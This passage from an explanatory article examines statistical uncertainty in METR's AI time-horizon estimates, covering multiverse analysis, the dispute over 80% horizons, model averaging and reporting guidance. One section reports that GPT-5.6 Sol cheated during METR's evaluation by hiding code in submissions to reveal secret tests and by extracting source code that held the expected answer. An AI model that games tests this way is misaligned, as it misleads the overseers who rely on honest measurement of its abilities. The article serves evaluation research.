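| Weibull | 11.2 | 6.8 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| Logistic with the shared slope | 8.4 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 5.6 |

METR's published figure is the highest of the sixteen, and the median is about 7.1 hours. The four curves' estimates also agree much better after the noise correction. On all tasks, they range from 8.4 to 12.0 hours without the correction and from 6.8 to 7.9 hours with it.

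In a multiverse analysis, the analyst runs every combination of defensible choices and shows all the results. Testing one choice at a time is not enough, because the effects overlap. Leaving out the public tasks shortens the standard estimate by 40%, and the noise correction shortens it by 36%. Making both changes gives 5.3 hours, compared with the 4.6 hours expected if the effects multiplied.

The table also depends on which alternatives Barry tried. Most of them shorten the horizon, but others would lengthen it. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%, which would turn 12 hours into about 15 to 18 hours. METR leaves these attempts out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. In its note on limitations, METR adds that averaging the successful timings with an arithmetic instead of a geometric mean would raise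 the averages by about 25%.

### When scoring matters more than sampling

In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an AI system from OpenAI, and detected cheating more often than in any public system it had tested with the same agent software. In some runs, the system hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. In another task, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended mostly on how METR scored the runs with cheating.

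| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The interval for the first estimate excludes both of the others. A reader who saw only "11.3 hours (5 to 40)" would not know that another scoring rule gives a horizon more than twenty times as long.

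The three rules also measure different things. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the system completes tasks legitimately when it is free to cheat. This can understate what the system could do honestly, because it might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on without cheating. Counting cheating as success measures how often the system gets a passing score by any means. Leaving the runs out would estimate honest ability only if the system cheated equally often on tasks it could and couldn't solve honestly, which is doubtful because a system may cheat mainly when it is stuck. Leaving them out also left METR with no results on several of the most informative long tasks.

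METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading systems. It also notes that prompts and task wording can change how often a system cheats, so the same system might get different horizons under different instructions.

### The dispute over 80% horizons

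In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss also claimed that METR's 80% horizons are roughly ten times too long. The claim depends on the difference between two kinds of horizon. Moss's "typical" horizon is the task length, in human time, at which a system succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for that length. The "marginal" horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time on a task picked at random from those of that length.

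Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes on tasks of average difficulty, and its success curve on those tasks has a slope of 1.5. At every length, a third of the tasks are of average difficulty, a third are as hard as average tasks eight times as long, and a third are as easy as average tasks an eighth as long. The typical 80% horizon, based on the average tasks alone, is 24 minutes. At that length, the system succeeds on 80% of the average tasks, 15% of the hard ones and 99% of the easy ones, or 65% overall. Tasks must be as short as 8.5 minutes for the overall rate to reach 80%. The 50% horizon is 60 minutes by either definition, because the hard and easy tasks balance out at that level.

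For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss calculated a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 48 seconds. METR's figure was about 15 minutes. Moss argued that people who want to know whether a system can handle a task need the marginal horizon, and that METR was reporting something close to the typical one.

METR staff agreed about which horizon matters but replied that their method already approximates it. The data METR fits its curve to include both easy and hard one-hour tasks, and this variety makes the curve shallower. Moss accepted that METR's figure isn't the typical horizon but doubted that it could be the marginal one, because METR's model has no term for differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length, and so can't average over them.

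METR has the better argument. Nguyen and Fithian define the success curve as the average success rate across tasks that take humans a given time. An analyst can estimate that average directly from the pooled results, without modelling how those tasks differ. The estimate can still be wrong if the pooled curve isn't logistic.

#### Why one recorded time is not enough

The definitions don't explain the whole gap. For the strongest system in Moss's original post, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, while Moss's marginal horizon was about 5 minutes. A statistician who works with METR suggested that the difference came from tasks whose human times are estimates. Moss used one spread for all tasks, so errors in those times would look like real differences in difficulty. The statistician's Bayesian model, which calculated horizons from tasks with measured times, gave 80% horizons about twice as long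 as METR's for recent systems.

With one recorded time per task, the results can't separate timing noise from a real spread in difficulty. Suppose that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of a task's true length, with some scatter, and that the recorded time differs from the true one by random noise. If everything follows a normal distribution, these two settings produce exactly the same data:

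| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of true log times | 4 | 3 |
| Variance of timing noise | 0 | 1 |
| Rise in difficulty per unit of true log time | 0.75 | 1 |
| Variance of real differences in difficulty | 1.75 | 1 |
| *Variance of recorded log times* | 4 | 4 |
| *Variance of difficulties* | 4 | 4 |
| *Covariance of recorded log times and difficulties* | 3 | 3 |

Even if unlimited runs revealed every task's difficulty, the analyst would have only the three italicized quantities to work out the four unknowns above them. The 80% horizon depends on which setting is true. For example, a system might solve every task up to the average difficulty, fail every harder one, and have a 50% horizon of an hour. Measured by true task length, its 80% horizon would be 14 minutes in setting A and 26 minutes in setting B.

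A second independent timing of each task would distinguish the two settings. In setting A the two timings would always agree, while in setting B the difference between their logarithms would have a variance of 2. METR's public files contain only one averaged time per task, and Moss expected any attempt to model the noise from them to depend mostly on the prior. METR has the individual timings and used them to estimate the noise for its March 2026 note, but most of its longest tasks have no measured times.

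### Combining models that disagree

If several models pass every check, the analyst can report the range of their estimates. For Claude Opus 4.6, the sixteen estimates range from 5.2 to 12.0 hours. A range has no probability attached, and one implausible model can widen it, so the analyst should decide in advance which models qualify. One possible rule is to keep every model whose held-out score lies within one standard error of the best. A range of point estimates also leaves out sampling error. METR's bootstrap interval for a single curve, from 5 to 66 hours, is much wider than the differences between the curves.

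Bayesian model averaging weights each model in proportion to its prior probability multiplied by the probability it assigned to the observed results. This works well if one of the models is true and the likelihood is right, but the weights can become far too extreme if the runs are related. Suppose one curve's log score is better by 0.01 per run. Over 228 tasks with eight independent runs each, that would favour the curve by about 80 million to 1. If each of the 79 families counted as one observation, the ratio would be 2.2 to 1. The relative weights of observationally equivalent models depend only on their priors.

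Stacking instead chooses the weights that give the combined prediction the best held-out score. It does not assume that any of the models is true, and near-identical models have to split one weight between them. However, the weights can be almost arbitrary where the models agree. The logistic and Weibull curves that match at both of METR's reported horizons nearly coincide on tasks of up to an hour, so results in that range would barely constrain their weights. On 16-hour tasks their predictions differ about tenfold, and a stacked forecast could fall anywhere between the two.

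A multiverse analysis assigns no weights to its estimates, but readers may weight them equally by counting them. Twelve of the sixteen estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 are below eight hours. This doesn't mean there is a 75% probability that the true horizon is below eight hours, because adding three more curves that behave like the Weibull does on all tasks without a noise correction would change the count to twelve of nineteen.

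None of these methods can combine estimates of different quantities. An average of the three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol would not describe its performance under any scoring rule.

### What the guidance asks for

Earlier guidance on evaluation statistics dealt mainly with sampling error. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller of Anthropic recommended reporting standard errors with benchmark scores, grouping related questions when calculating those errors, and comparing systems question by question. These methods estimate average scores, so they do not require choosing between success curves.

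Analysts use HiBayES, a framework that the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, to fit hierarchical Bayesian models to results with several levels, such as runs within tasks, and to compare candidate models formally. Such a comparison can reject a poor model, but when several models score about the same, reporting only the top one hides the disagreement among them.

NIST AI 800-3 (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, addresses a different choice. It distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of test questions from accuracy on the wider population of questions they represent. The second needs a wider interval because the test questions are only a sample of that population. METR redraws task families, so its interval applies to the wider population. For an interval that applied only to the 228 tasks in the suite, METR would redraw only the runs.

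Analysts can also publish a judgement of their overall uncertainty next to the statistical interval. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR did this in November 2026, when it estimated that Anthropic was improving its systems 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95% interval was 1.5 to 2.8, but METR warned that the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3. It also noted that the index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to check, and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow.

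### A checklist and a sample report

A report on a fitted model should state:

- what the estimate describes: these tasks or others like them, and a task of average difficulty or a random one
- which curve, tasks, weights and scoring rule the analyst used, and which of these choices came after seeing the results
- what the interval resamples and what it holds fixed
- the estimate from every model that survived, with held-out scores and the standard errors of their differences
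- what happens when alternative choices are combined
- which values come from a convention or a prior
- which conclusions change from one fit to another
- what new data would separate the remaining models

The analyst should also publish each run's result and each human timing, so that others can fit models the analyst did not consider.

For Claude Opus 4.6, a short report could read:

The 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's software tasks is between 5 and 12 hours in all sixteen fits, each of which uses one of four success curves and one of two sets of tasks, with or without a correction for noise in the human times. METR's standard curve, fitted to all tasks without the correction, gives 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours that reflects only the uncertainty from sampling tasks and runs. The horizon exceeds eight hours only in the four fits that include the public tasks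 and leave the noise uncorrected. None of the fits accounts for failed human attempts, and doing so would probably lengthen the horizon. The fits use only the success or failure of whole runs, so they do not show whether the system becomes less likely to fail as it works.
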